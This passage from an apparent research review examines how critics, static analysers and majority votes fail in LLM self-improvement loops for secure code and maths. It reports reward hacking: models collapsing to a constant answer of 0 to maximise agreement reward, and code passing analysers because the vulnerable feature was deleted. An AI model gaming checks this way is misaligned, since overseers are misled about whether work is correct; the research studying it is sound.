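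One published example shows what CodeQL can overlook. Qwen2.5-Coder, steered by CodeGuard+, was asked for a function that runs a backup script and records the start time, end time and exit status. The function it wrote checks that the script exists and then passes its name to the shell program bash. CodeQL reported nothing, even with an extended set of rules for command injection. The function keeps the filename separate from the command, so an attacker can't add a second command to the name, as in the earlier file-type example. But whoever supplies the script chooses every command in it, and the function runs them all without checking.

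Dai and colleagues count this as command injection. Someone else might argue that the user asked for a function that runs a supplied script, and that the danger depends on who can supply one. So even labels assigned by hand rest on assumptions about the attacker.

### Programs that pass because the code is gone

A program can also pass an analyser because it no longer does anything. When Dai and colleagues applied PromSec to GPT-3.5, the share of programs that passed Bandit rose from 75.4% to 84.7%, and the share that passed Bearer rose by a similar amount. On the same tasks, the share that passed all their unit tests fell from 50.8% to 31.7%, and the share that passed both the unit tests and all three analysers fell from 32.2% to 24.5%.

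The researchers then read 183 cases in which one of the four methods had replaced a working but insecure program from DeepSeek-Coder with one that passed the analysers but did not work. In about 143 of them, the new program left out the vulnerable code. Eight outputs were nonsense, such as the word "task" repeated, and nine ignored the instructions. Another eight were still vulnerable in ways the analysers had missed. Most of the rest were incomplete.

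In one task, DeepSeek-Coder had to write a program that creates a list of files, each containing a random number. Its original program passed every unit test but built a folder path from unchecked outside input, which could let an attacker write elsewhere on the disk. With CodeGuard+, the model produced only the import statements and the first line of the function. A pipeline without functional tests would add this incomplete program to the dataset as a secure example.

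PromSec dropped the vulnerable code most often, in 58 of its 63 cases. Its loop stops when Bandit reports no issues, and deleting a feature can meet that condition just as repairing it can.

The four methods also sometimes introduced vulnerabilities. For a task that involved copying a spreadsheet, Qwen2.5-Coder originally read the data and wrote it to a new file. With CodeGuard+, it inserted both file locations into a shell command, which allows command injection. On average, 4% to 7% of the programs that the analysers had rated secure became insecure, depending on the collection.

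### What remained after the model criticised its own code

The hand check by Dai and colleagues covered only a few dozen programs. Firouzi and Ghafari labelled 1,080 in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation and Vulnerability Detection* (2026). GPT-4o had written each program, criticised it and then improved it, a method called recursive criticism and improvement (RCI). An earlier comparison of prompts had found that RCI produced the most secure code.

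The programs came from 108 Python tasks, with ten attempts at each. Every task was designed to elicit one weakness from a list of the 25 most dangerous types. One trained reviewer checked all the programs for the weakness their task targeted. A second independently checked one program per task, and the two agreed almost perfectly. A faculty expert settled any disputes that discussion did not resolve.

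The reviewers found that 39% of the programs still had the targeted weakness. They did not look for other weaknesses, so the true share of vulnerable programs may be higher. They also did not label code written without the critique, so the study cannot show how much the critique helped.

Firouzi and Ghafari then compared their labels with the reports of CodeQL and Semgrep, another static analyser. The true share of secure programs was 61%. CodeQL rated 80% of the programs secure and Semgrep rated 60% secure, but Semgrep was often wrong about which ones. CodeQL missed 66% of the vulnerable programs and Semgrep missed 46%.

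The published rates make it possible to calculate what a dataset filtered by these tools would contain:

| Filter | Programs accepted | Accepted programs that are vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,080 | 39% |
| CodeQL | about 866 | 32% |
| Semgrep | about 643 | 30% |
| Both must accept | about 595 | 30% |

Adding CodeQL to Semgrep removed about 17 more vulnerable programs and about 30 more secure ones, so the vulnerable share barely changed. The two tools tended to miss the same flaws. Both missed about 42% of the vulnerable programs, compared with the 30% expected if their misses had been independent. Two analysers from different developers can therefore share blind spots, much as two language models do.

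Some of GPT-4o's critiques gave general advice, such as to sanitise inputs, while others named a specific function, line or weakness type and prescribed a change. Of the programs that received specific critiques, 64% were secure, compared with 56% of those that received general ones. Specific criticism may not have caused the difference, because GPT-4o might find it easier to be specific about weaknesses it already knows how to avoid.

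Both the critic and the analysers missed one flaw. A web function was supposed to redirect visitors only to pages on example.com, and GPT-4o's improved version checked the address against a text pattern. An address such as "https://example.com@evil.com" can pass this kind of check, but a browser treats "example.com" as a username and goes to evil.com. GPT-4o often presented this code as secure. When the researchers mentioned "open redirect risks" or ways of disguising an address, it found and fixed the remaining flaws. As with the mistranslated mice, it could fix the error but had not found it on its own.

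### The same critique, tested by attack

Labelling vulnerabilities does not show whether the programs work. *SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, applied RCI to two benchmarks that run both functional tests and attacks. CWEval has 119 short programming tasks, and BaxBench has 392 tasks, each to write the server side of a web application. The researchers generated one program per task, with and without the critique.

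| Model and benchmark | Programs that work | Working programs that are secure | Programs that work and are secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, CWEval | 68.9% → 48.7% | 59.8% → 75.9% | 41.2% → 37.0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, CWEval | 84.9% → 59.7% | 71.3% → 95.8% | 60.5% → 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, BaxBench | 12.8% → 13.5% | 30.0% → 54.7% | 3.8% → 7.4% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, BaxBench | 52.6% → 38.5% | 65.0% → 79.5% | 34.2% → 30.6% |

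The middle column shows improvement everywhere, but it counts only working programs. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini on CWEval, the percentages correspond to 72 secure and 29 insecure working programs before the critique, and 68 secure and 3 insecure after it. The critique removed most of the insecure working programs without increasing the number of secure ones. The small drops in the last column for CWEval are not statistically significant. Qwen2.5-14B did improve on BaxBench, from a very low starting point.

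Patir and colleagues describe how a sensible security change can break a program. One task required a function to list files using the system command "ls -1". After criticising its code, Qwen2.5-14B rewrote it to list the files without calling the shell, which blocked command injection but did not meet the task's requirement. In another task, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini switched to a more modern form of encryption, and the decryption code could no longer decrypt the result.

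A functional test can filter out the broken programs before training, so the critique still reduces the share of insecure programs in the dataset. But this filtering also shrinks the dataset and removes tasks on which the model overcorrects.

### Attacking programs that static analysers passed

Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, measured how often code that passes static analysis can be exploited when it runs. They scanned 1,355 Python programs with Bandit and Semgrep, and 654 produced no warning from either tool. They then examined those 654 in two further steps:

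1. An AI agent based on OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano read each program and looked up official descriptions of any weakness it suspected. The researchers ran it five times and kept suspicions that appeared in at least three runs. This left 394 suspected weaknesses in 235 programs.
2. A second agent, based on the same model, wrote attacks and ran them in an isolated environment without network access. A weakness counted as confirmed if at least three of five runs reported a successful exploit.

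The attacks confirmed 120 weaknesses in 83 programs, or 12.7% of those that had passed both analysers. Including programs with partial evidence of an exploit raises the total to 95, or 14.5%. The true share could be higher, because the agents attacked only programs they already suspected, and a failed attack does not show that a program is secure.

This is not an estimate for ordinary AI-written code, because the programs came from security benchmarks and many were risky or vulnerable by design. One collection, RedCode, accounted for 106 of the 120 confirmed weaknesses. In SecurityEval, whose tasks are closer to normal programming, the attacks confirmed only 2 of 37 suspected weaknesses.

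Running an attack provides evidence from outside the model, but here the model also decided which attack to write and whether the result counted. Pourleyli and colleagues warn that the two agents may therefore confirm each other's mistakes. The agents confirmed all 29 suspicions about two closely related types of weak random-number generation. These confirmations may show only what the first agent had already read in the code, that the program uses an ordinary random-number generator rather than one designed for security. Without these two types, the confirmation rate falls from 30% to 25%.

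The most common confirmed weakness was excessive use of memory or computing time, which can make a service unavailable but often does less damage than a break-in. None of the suspected code injection weaknesses, which are more serious, led to a confirmed attack.

Pipelines still rely on static analysers because they are much faster. Scanning all 1,355 programs took 77 seconds, while the two agents took almost 29 hours to check the programs that remained.

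### Ten rounds of revision

A program that starts out secure can also lose its protections as a model revises it. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) started with ten C and Java programs that analysers and experts had found free of vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised each program ten times in a row under each of four prompt styles, with no human intervention between rounds, producing 400 versions. The prompts asked for greater efficiency, new features, better security, or simply better code.

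After each round, the researchers looked for vulnerabilities with several static analysers and a manual review. They found 387 distinct ones in total. Programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the early versions and 6.2 in the last three rounds.

In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on 24 Python and Java programs, each with its own defences and tests. GPT-4o revised each program ten times under each of the same four kinds of request, making 96 chains of revisions. Semgrep detected more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start in 43.7% of the chains.

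| Request | Vulnerabilities found by Shukla and colleagues (critical ones) | Chains that got worse in SCAFFOLD-CEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 (29) | 52.8% |
| Improve efficiency | 124 (37) | 38.2% |
| Improve the code, unspecified | 67 (14) | 44.5% |
| Improve security | 38 (7) | 28.6% |

In both experiments, requests for better security did the least harm, but they still did some. Shukla and colleagues found that 27% of the security-focused revisions made the program more secure overall, mostly in the first three rounds. Those revisions added missing checks and fixed obvious memory errors. Later revisions often replaced standard encryption libraries with home-made code, or stacked several layers of validation that did not fit together. More complex programs also tended to have more vulnerabilities, whichever request had made them complex.

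The other requests gave the model a reason to remove protections. When asked for more speed, GPT-4o removed the bounds checks from a memory function in the first round. By the seventh round, the function had its own memory manager, which could use memory it had already released. When asked for general improvements to a database program, GPT-4o simplified the queries in round two by removing the mechanism that separates user input from commands.

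Chen and colleagues used Semgrep only to measure the outcome of the 96 GPT-4o chains. In a separate experiment with GPT-5-Nano, they made it the critic and rejected any revision that introduced a vulnerability it could detect. They then had Claude Opus 4.5, which took no part in the loop, review the first and last version of each program for weakened protections.

| Loop | Chains that got worse according to Semgrep | Chains that got worse according to the reviewer |
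|---|---|---|
| No protection | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Self-Refine | 11.5% | 10.4% |
| Semgrep rejects revisions | 0% | 20.8% |
| Tests and Semgrep reject revisions | 0% | 12.5% |
| Full SCAFFOLD-CEGIS system | 0% | 2.1% |

Semgrep's own figure had to be zero because the loop rejected any change that would raise it. The reviewer still found damage that Semgrep had missed. For instance, when asked to simplify a program, the model deleted a function that validated user input. This removed a layer of defence, but the database queries still had another protection, so Semgrep detected no known vulnerability pattern.

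Chen and colleagues argue that the Semgrep filter made matters worse because clean scans led the model to make larger changes. Their data give this little support. The loops with and without the filter changed almost the same number of lines, about 71,000 and 72,000. The increase from 12.5% to 20.8% is from 12 to 20 of 96 chains, which could be chance. The safer conclusion is that the filter did not prevent hidden damage.

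The full system did much better. It lists the functions and checks that protect a program and rejects revisions that remove them. It also runs tests, scans with Semgrep and limits the size of each change. The reviewer is a language model and may raise false alarms, but comparing the same program before and after revision cancels some of that error. The researchers confirmed three of the cases by hand.

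### Why another revision loop reported steady gains

Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025), in *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, found the opposite trend. In Reflexion, a model revises its work after seeing its earlier attempts and feedback on what went wrong. Five open models wrote programs for 1,404 tasks in eight languages and revised them three times. The average share of secure programs rose from 70.74% to 76.74% after one round, 78.40% after two and 79.43% after three.

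The feedback was much more informative than a request for better security. After each round, Meta's Insecure Code Detector, the rule-based tool behind CyberSecEval's scores, listed the types of weakness it had found and gave short hints. The prompt asked for small, targeted changes. In the experiments by Shukla and colleagues and in the 96 GPT-4o chains, the model had to find the flaws itself, and three of the four kinds of request did not ask about security. This fits Kamoi and colleagues' conclusion that models revise well when the feedback is reliable.

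The starting point also matters. About 29% of the programs in the Reflexion study were insecure at first, so there was much to repair. Shukla and colleagues started with programs that had no known vulnerabilities and could only get worse. A simple calculation shows how one loop could produce both trends. If a share s of programs is insecure, and a round repairs a fraction r of these and breaks a fraction g of the secure ones, then

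change in the insecure share = (1 − s)g − sr

With r = 0.3 and g = 0.01, a batch that is 27% insecure improves by 7.4 points in one round, close to the first-round gain of QwenCoder, the best model in the Reflexion study. A batch with no insecure programs gets worse by one point. Both would settle at about 3% insecure. The initial share of insecure programs can therefore explain the direction of the change, but not why more than a quarter of GPT-4o's security-focused chains got worse. Differences in feedback, the number of rounds and the size of the programs probably explain more of the worsening.

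The third difference is the measuring tool. In the Reflexion study, the Insecure Code Detector both supplied the feedback and scored the result, so the measured gain of 8.7 points was not independent of the critic. Part of it may come from flaws that were not fixed but rewritten in ways the detector's rules no longer match. To keep answers that weren't complete code from passing as secure, Datta and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify them and counted them as insecure. They ran no functional tests, so a complete program that no longer performed its task could still count as secure.

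*Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (Yan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) used CodeQL to score two ways of helping models reduce weaknesses in their code. In the first, each model listed likely weaknesses before writing the program, and CodeQL was used just to score the result. The targeted weakness became only 1.9% less common on average across eight models, although GPT-4o improved by 12.4%. In the second, the models repaired their programs using CodeQL's reports, and all eight improved. The second result is not independent of the critic, as the first is, because CodeQL both guided the repairs and scored them. Both results exclude tasks whose weakness type CodeQL cannot detect, which removed 274 of 1,345 tasks from one benchmark.

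| Experiment | What guided the revisions | What measured security | Outcome | Independent measurement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shukla and colleagues | The model, given a general request | Several analysers and manual review | Worse over ten rounds | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o chains | The model, given a general request | Semgrep | 43.7% of chains worse | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, Semgrep filter | Semgrep's rejections | Semgrep; a separate model | 0% worse; 20.8% worse | No; yes |
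| Patir and colleagues, RCI | The model's own critique | Executed attacks and functional tests | Fewer working, secure programs in three of four cases | Yes |
| Datta and colleagues | Insecure Code Detector's reports | Insecure Code Detector | 8.7 points better | **No** |
| Yan and colleagues, repair | CodeQL's reports | CodeQL | Better for all eight models | **No** |

The two clearest gains in the table are the only two without an independent measurement. They may still be real, since those loops also gave the models the best feedback. Running attacks and functional tests on the revised programs from the Reflexion study would show whether the gains come from better feedback or from the lack of an independent check.

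### Shared errors and gaps in an analyser

A flaw may survive a loop because of gaps in the analyser's rules or because the generator and critic share a blind spot. In the programs that Pourleyli and colleagues scanned, neither Bandit nor Semgrep reported any cases of CWE-916, which covers password hashing that is too fast to resist guessing, but the attack agents confirmed nine. A gap like this is the same whichever model wrote the code. Scanning again does not help, and closing the gap requires adding a rule or using a tool that already has one.

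A language model's misses depend more on the prompt. GPT-4o overlooked the redirect flaw when it reviewed its own code and found it after a hint, which no static analyser could do. Because GPT-4o was both generator and critic, the miss could come from a shared blind spot, but the flaw could also be one that most models overlook. To distinguish these explanations, several models would have to review one another's programs, as in VeriMap, but with executed attacks instead of the answer key. Dai and colleagues had two other models review Mistral's code, but those critics rejected almost everything, so we can learn little about shared errors from their few misses.

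The distinction affects the remedy. Replacing GPT-4o with another model as the critic might catch the redirect flaw, but it would not fix a missing Semgrep rule. A new Semgrep rule would catch that pattern in code from any model, including models that share the misconception.

Retraining a generator on code that passed an analyser can make the analyser's gap behave like a shared blind spot, because the generator learns from the flaws the analyser missed. For example, filtering Firouzi and Ghafari's programs with both analysers would leave a training set in which about 30% of the programs were vulnerable.

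## Training loops tested against a hidden answer key

In August 2026, Rajput and colleagues ran a training loop on mathematics problems with known answers, which they hid from the critic. They then counted the errors that the critic had accepted. With a large set of programs, researchers can only estimate how many flaws a critic lets through, because nobody has a complete list of them.

The research was on cascades, in which a cheap model answers every query and a more expensive one replaces only the answers that a critic rejects. In the corrective loop, the cheap model also trains on these replacements. If this training improves the cheap model, the critic should reject fewer answers each round and the system should cost less to run.

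The generators were six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the critics were OpenAI models. The problems came from GSM8K and from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The critic received the problem and the worked solution but not the correct answer. A separate program compared the final answer with the answer key, and its result never affected which answers the system delivered or trained on. The researchers kept the critic's prompt and settings fixed, so any change in its verdicts had to come from the generator's answers.

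### Better generators and better critics

On GSM8K, gpt-4o-mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest generator and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter one. Its acceptance rates were similar for the three largest generators, so the rise seems to level off. Rajput and colleagues attribute the rise to the subtler errors of stronger models. Shared errors could also contribute, since more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes.

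The measured rise may be too large because of how answers were checked against the key. The 32-billion-parameter generator got 67 of 300 problems wrong, or 22%. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports an error rate of only 12% on GSM8K for Qwen3-4B-Base, a much smaller though newer model. *R-Zero* used GPT-4o to compare answers with the key, while Rajput and colleagues required an exact match. If exact matching marked some right answers as wrong because of their format, the critic's correct acceptances of those answers would count as false ones. This would affect the strongest generators most, because they make the fewest real errors.

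This objection applies less to the results on MATH, where the researchers checked answers for mathematical equivalence. Strong critics rejected nearly every answer that was wrong according to the key. With the 7-billion-parameter generator, β was 0.42 for gpt-4o-mini and between 0.05 and 0.09 for gpt-4.1 and gpt-5-mini.

The improvement came with some needless rejections. The generator got 39% of 200 problems wrong, but gpt-4.1 rejected 46% of its answers. If gpt-4.1 accepted 5% of the wrong answers, about 74 of its 92 rejections were of wrong answers and 18 were of right ones, which is about 15% of all the right answers.

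Rajput and colleagues conclude that a cascade with a strong critic loses the saving it is supposed to provide, because the expensive model handles nearly half the queries. But most of those queries needed a better answer anyway. The tradeoff looks good for someone building a dataset, since the same figures imply that about 4% of the accepted answers would be wrong, compared with 39% of the drafts.

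### A loop that damaged its generator

The researchers then ran the corrective loop on GSM8K, with the 7-billion-parameter model as generator and gpt-4o-mini as critic. Each round, they started again from the original generator and trained it on all the corrections collected so far. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

The critic measured an error rate near 3% in the delivered answers in every round, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. An untrained copy of the generator, used with the same critic, delivered about 13% wrong answers throughout, so the training loop never did better than the untrained copy.

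A fixed critic never rejects an answer it has already accepted, so only the replacement answers can add to the critic-measured error. Most of the gap between true and critic-measured error therefore appears without any training. With the untrained generator, true error was already about 12%, four times the critic-measured 3%.

Rajput and colleagues argue that no measure computed through the critic would reveal the damage. This is certain for the accepted answers but less certain for the rejection rate, which should rise if the generator starts making more errors that the critic can detect.

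The loop also failed with a 1.5-billion-parameter generator and with every model tried as the source of corrections. Two of these models came from OpenAI and one was a larger Qwen2.5 model, so differences between model families don't fully explain the failures. The generator was trained only on the hardest problems, with answers in another model's style. In some runs, this training eventually broke the generator's output format, and measured error rose to 100%. Part of the increase may therefore come from incorrectly formatted answers rather than reduced mathematical ability.

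Each training run used a single random seed, so the path from 14% to 32% could look different in another run. The gap between 3% and the true error is too large to be explained by the choice of seed. The experiment cannot show what happens to accepted errors in a loop that improves its generator, because this one never did. It also did not test the self-training loop.

### Why accepted errors tend to remain

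The theory in the same paper covers a loop that does work. It divides the generator's errors into those the critic detects and those it accepts. As shares of all answers, these are

d = q(1 − β) and b = qβ

In the corrective loop, each round of training removes a fraction c of the detected errors. Accepted errors produce no corrections, so training does not target them. It may still fix some of them, because a generator that learns from one mistake can avoid similar ones. Let γ be the amount of accepted error that disappears for each unit of detected error removed. Then

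d′ = (1 − c)d

b′ = b − γ(d − d′)

where d′ and b′ are the values after the round. With repeated rounds, d shrinks to zero, so the reductions in d add up to its starting value, d₀. The accepted error therefore tends to

b∞ = b₀ − γd₀ = q₀β₀ − γq₀(1 − β₀)

where q₀ and β₀ are the rates before training. Users also receive any replacement answers that are wrong. If those become negligible, delivered error tends to at most q₀β₀.

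Before any training, the loop's output already has an error of q₀β₀, plus any errors in the replacements. If γ is zero, training makes the system more efficient because the critic has fewer answers to reject, but it does not reduce the errors the critic accepts.

In the first section's example of 1,000 drafts, q₀ is 0.3 and β₀ is 0.2, so the floor is at most 6%. The detected errors make up 24% of drafts. If γ were 0.25, correcting them would also remove the whole 6%. How much the floor matters depends on how far corrections generalise, and nobody has measured γ in a loop between language models.

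In the self-training loop, accepted errors enter the training set as if they were right. This adds a term that increases b by αb each round, where α measures how strongly the generator learns those errors. The equation lets b grow without limit, so it can describe only a limited number of rounds.

The derivation assumes that the kinds of error the critic misses stay the same. Rajput and colleagues consider this their least realistic assumption, because a real critic's blind spots depend on the answers it sees, and those change as the generator learns.

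### The floor in a simulation

Rajput and colleagues could not test the floor with their real loop, so they simulated one in which training does help. The generator is a simple classifier that sorts inputs into ten classes and improves with more examples. For 70% of the inputs, the critic accepts whatever the generator chooses. For the rest, it accepts only answers that match those of its own, stronger classifier. The loop replaces every rejected answer with the true one.

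The generator starts with an error rate of 43.8%, and the critic accepts 76.4% of its errors, so q₀β₀ is about 0.334. The table gives averages over 20 runs of eight rounds each.

| Loop | Delivered error | Critic-measured error | Generator's own error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.334 | 0.048 | 0.438 |
| Training on corrections | 0.249 | 0.046 | 0.304 |
| Training on corrections and accepted outputs | 0.296 | 0.045 | 0.356 |
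| Perfect critic | 0 | 0 | 0.248 |

Training on corrections brought delivered error below q₀β₀. The difference implies a γ of about 0.83, so corrections generalised very well to inputs where the critic was blind. Adding accepted outputs to the training data removed about half of this benefit. The self-training loop did not push delivered error above q₀β₀, although Rajput and colleagues had expected that it might.

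A floor follows almost directly from the set-up, because the researchers built a critic that accepts every answer in one region, so the loop never corrects an error there. The zero error with a perfect critic is also automatic, because the loop replaces every wrong answer with the true one. The generator itself is still wrong on 24.8% of inputs.

A further control separates the effect on training from the effect on delivery. With a perfect critic and a generator trained only on its own wrong answers, the generator's own error ended at 0.283, compared with 0.304 with the flawed critic. The errors missing from the training data therefore made the generator only about 2 points worse. Most of the 24.9% delivered error came from the critic still passing wrong answers. The missing corrections might increase error more in a less adaptable generator.

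The researchers also tried two remedies. In the first, four critics with independent blind regions checked every answer, and the loop rejected an answer if any of them flagged it. This lowered β from 0.76 to 0.40 and delivered error from 0.25 to 0.14, but required four checks per answer. Real critics would probably help less, since models from different families share many errors.

The second remedy was to check randomly chosen answers against the truth and add the corrections to the training data. Auditing 40% of the items lowered delivered error only to 0.22, because many audits fell on items the critic could already judge. Auditing the critic's weak points would do more, but nothing in the loop identifies them. Rajput and colleagues suggest auditing the answers about which the critic is least certain, but that would miss any error the critic accepts with confidence.

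### When the majority answer is the critic

Some loops have no separate critic. The generator answers each question several times, and the loop treats the most common answer as correct. Reinforcement learning then rewards every attempt that matches it. This method needs no answer key and can be used on any question with a short final answer.

Majority voting often beats a single attempt because a model's wrong answers to a question may differ while its right answers agree. But its reliability varies sharply between questions. When the majority is right, the vote accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. If a model instead gives one wrong answer in 50% of attempts, the right answer in 30%, and other wrong answers in 20%, the vote accepts 50 of every 70 wrong attempts and rejects all the right ones. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, rewarding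 agreement with the majority concentrates the model's answers on its most common one, right or wrong.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran such a loop on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model wrote 32 answers to each question, and the vote at every step used answers from the current model. The researchers trained the model on three sets of problems and tested it on three other sets of competition problems. For comparison, they also trained it with the real answer key.

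At first the two kinds of training gave similar results. With all three training sets, the self-trained model's accuracy peaked at roughly twice the original model's. With two of them, its peak accuracy matched that of the model trained with the answer key.

The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly three quarters of the final performance reached with the key. It then collapsed, while training with the key kept improving the model. The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. When the researchers read the outputs, they found almost random text followed by the same final answer for nearly every question. The same collapse occurred on an easier training set when the researchers trained on it for more than two passes.

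*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a given strength, the model correctly derived 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the maximum speed of a wheel, again after deriving the right result. The answer 0 earns the highest possible reward because all 32 attempts agree on it.

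In a collapse like this, training teaches the model to exploit a critic that rewards agreement. This differs from a shared blind spot because the model did not start out with 0 as its answer, and its reasoning still contained the right answer.

Shafayat and colleagues tried several ways to prevent the collapse:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they could locate by testing the model on 1% of the DAPO problems with known answers.
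- They took the votes once, from the original model, and kept those labels fixed. Training became more stable and reached similar accuracy.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. This delayed the collapse and brought accuracy close to that of training with the key on the whole set.

The first remedy requires an outside check, but the third can be done without one, because the researchers could also choose easy problems by how often the model's answers agreed.

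Small training sets seem safer too. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on a test of only 30 problems, it soon gave consistent answers to nearly every problem and then had little left to learn, so accuracy did not collapse. A study by He and colleagues found that small sets avoided collapse even when all of the model's initial majority answers were wrong.

### Label accuracy falls round by round

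R-Zero goes a step further and has a model write the questions as well. Two copies of the same base model take the roles of Challenger and Solver. Training rewards the Challenger for questions on which the Solver is uncertain:

reward = 1 − 2|p − ½|

Here p is the share of the Solver's ten answers that match its most common one. The reward is highest when p is one half, and a separate penalty discourages repetitive questions. The loop then keeps questions on which three to seven answers match the most common one, and trains the Solver to give that answer.

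Questions invented by a model have no answer key, so Huang and colleagues estimated the accuracy of the labels by comparing them with answers from GPT-4o and, separately, from Gemini. The table shows the results alongside the Solver's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks. The last two columns describe a variant in which one model plays both roles.

| Round | Labels right (GPT-4o as key) | Labels right (Gemini as key) | Solver's score | Labels right, one model | Score, one model |
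|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 42.6 | – | 42.6 |
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
| 4 | – | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

The two estimates differ by 8 to 14 points, so neither is exact. GPT-4o and Gemini make their own mistakes and may share some with the Solver. Still, both estimates clearly trend downward.

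Part of the fall comes from harder questions. The first-round Solver answered 59% of first-round questions correctly, as judged by GPT-4o, but only 47% of third-round questions. The loop selects the questions on which voting is least reliable. Its filter can't correct for this, because it treats five matching answers out of ten the same way whether they are right or wrong.

The Solver still improved for three rounds, and even after its score dropped in round four, it remained above its starting point. The single-model variant did worse on both measures, and its score began to fall after one round. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model becomes overconfident when it writes the questions it has to answer.

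They doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the decline. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked in the first round, when Gemini rated 70.6% of its labels correct. The 4-billion-parameter model in the table was still improving in the third round, when Gemini rated 48.8% of its labels correct. They suggest that training only on generated data may reduce the variety of a model's output or amplify its biases. The comparison does not rule out wrong labels as a cause, since a larger model may tolerate more of them.

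### Do wrong majorities cancel out?

A model can improve even when about half of its labels are wrong. To explain this, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the proof for a single question leaves out most of what happens in training, because a model updates its weights from a whole batch of questions at once. At normal batch sizes, a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, and the other questions account for the rest.

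A wrong label therefore matters mainly if it pushes the weights in the same direction as other wrong labels. In a batch of B questions, the combined push grows in proportion to B if the individual pushes share a direction, but only in proportion to √B if their directions are unrelated. If right labels share a direction and wrong ones do not, the combined push from the right labels will be much larger than that from the wrong ones in a large enough batch.

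Wilson and colleagues compared the update from majority labels with the update from the answer key in five models from two families. Their score is 1 when the two updates point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. Corrected for sampling noise, the score was about 1 for every model.

They then corrupted the answer key's rewards in two ways. Reversing a random 20% of them left the score at 1.01, within the margin of error of 1. Reversing the same share by length, so that training penalised the longest right responses and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, lowered the score to 0.29. With 31% reversed this way, the score was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the right direction. At each level, both tests had the same number of errors and differed only in the pattern of those errors.

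This is strong evidence that ordinary majority errors in mathematics do little harm to a single update. It also implies that majority errors should do harm when they share a cause. If a generator has misread a rule of tax law, it will give wrong majority answers to many questions for the same reason, and those errors will push the model in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues also expect majority labels to fail where misconceptions are widespread, but their experiments covered only mathematics.

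The benefit extended to questions outside the training set. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems. After 20 steps of majority training, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as expected by chance.

Even so, training with the answer key improved accuracy more. On 500 test problems, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with the key. Doubling the batch did not close the gap. Small errors may build up over successive updates. Over the nine steps the researchers compared, they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The training runs were also short and used one model. Shafayat and colleagues saw collapse only after hundreds of steps, when the model gave the same answer to every question, which is an error with a common direction.

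The two studies' findings on fixed labels, which come from the original model, differ. Shafayat and colleagues found that these labels made training more stable with little downside. Wilson and colleagues found that they were almost as accurate as fresh labels but produced much less of the update that the answer key would have produced. Both findings could be true if the model learns less per step from fixed labels but has a harder time exploiting them over a long run.

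### Later repairs

Newer loops are designed to make agreement harder to exploit. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes votes on both the original question and a rephrased version. In tests on three Qwen models, its voting accuracy stayed stable, while that of ordinary majority voting fell sharply. Rephrasing tests only whether an answer depends on the wording, so a misconception that survives the rewording would pass.

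Other methods add some human data. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) modifies R-Zero by showing the Challenger a few human-written examples and training the Solver on a mix of human and generated problems of medium difficulty. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), which also uses a limited amount of labelled data, shows that label accuracy need not fall. The accuracy of the model's own labels rose over three rounds, even as the selected problems became harder.

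*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vote with a judge and retrains it along with the Challenger and Solver. To avoid training the judge on its own verdicts, the method uses pairs of answers and infers which is better from how the models produced them. In one kind of pair, the Solver's answer ranks above the Challenger's, because only the Solver has been trained to answer questions. In the other, an answer the models assembled from solutions to subtasks ranks above the Solver's direct attempt.

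J-Zero kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the earlier methods in the comparison declined after two. It performed better with a retrained judge than with a fixed one. The judge began as an existing reward model, so the loop started with outside information.

The assumed order can also be wrong for an individual pair, since splitting a problem into parts sometimes introduces mistakes. If the Solver has misunderstood a rule, both its direct answer and the assembled one will probably contain the same error. The judge then learns to prefer the more complete answer without learning anything about the rule.

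## Critics corrected by evidence from outside the loop

J-Zero's judge brought outside information into its loop only once, at the start. Other loops keep adding it, in the form of experts' marks, readings from a measuring tool, test results or formal proofs. MirageCheck only made better use of what one model already knew, and Rajput and colleagues tested independent critics and random audits in a simulation with an artificial task. Loops that give real critics outside evidence are therefore the best reason to doubt that a critic's own errors must limit self-improvement.

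### Expert marks for mathematical proofs

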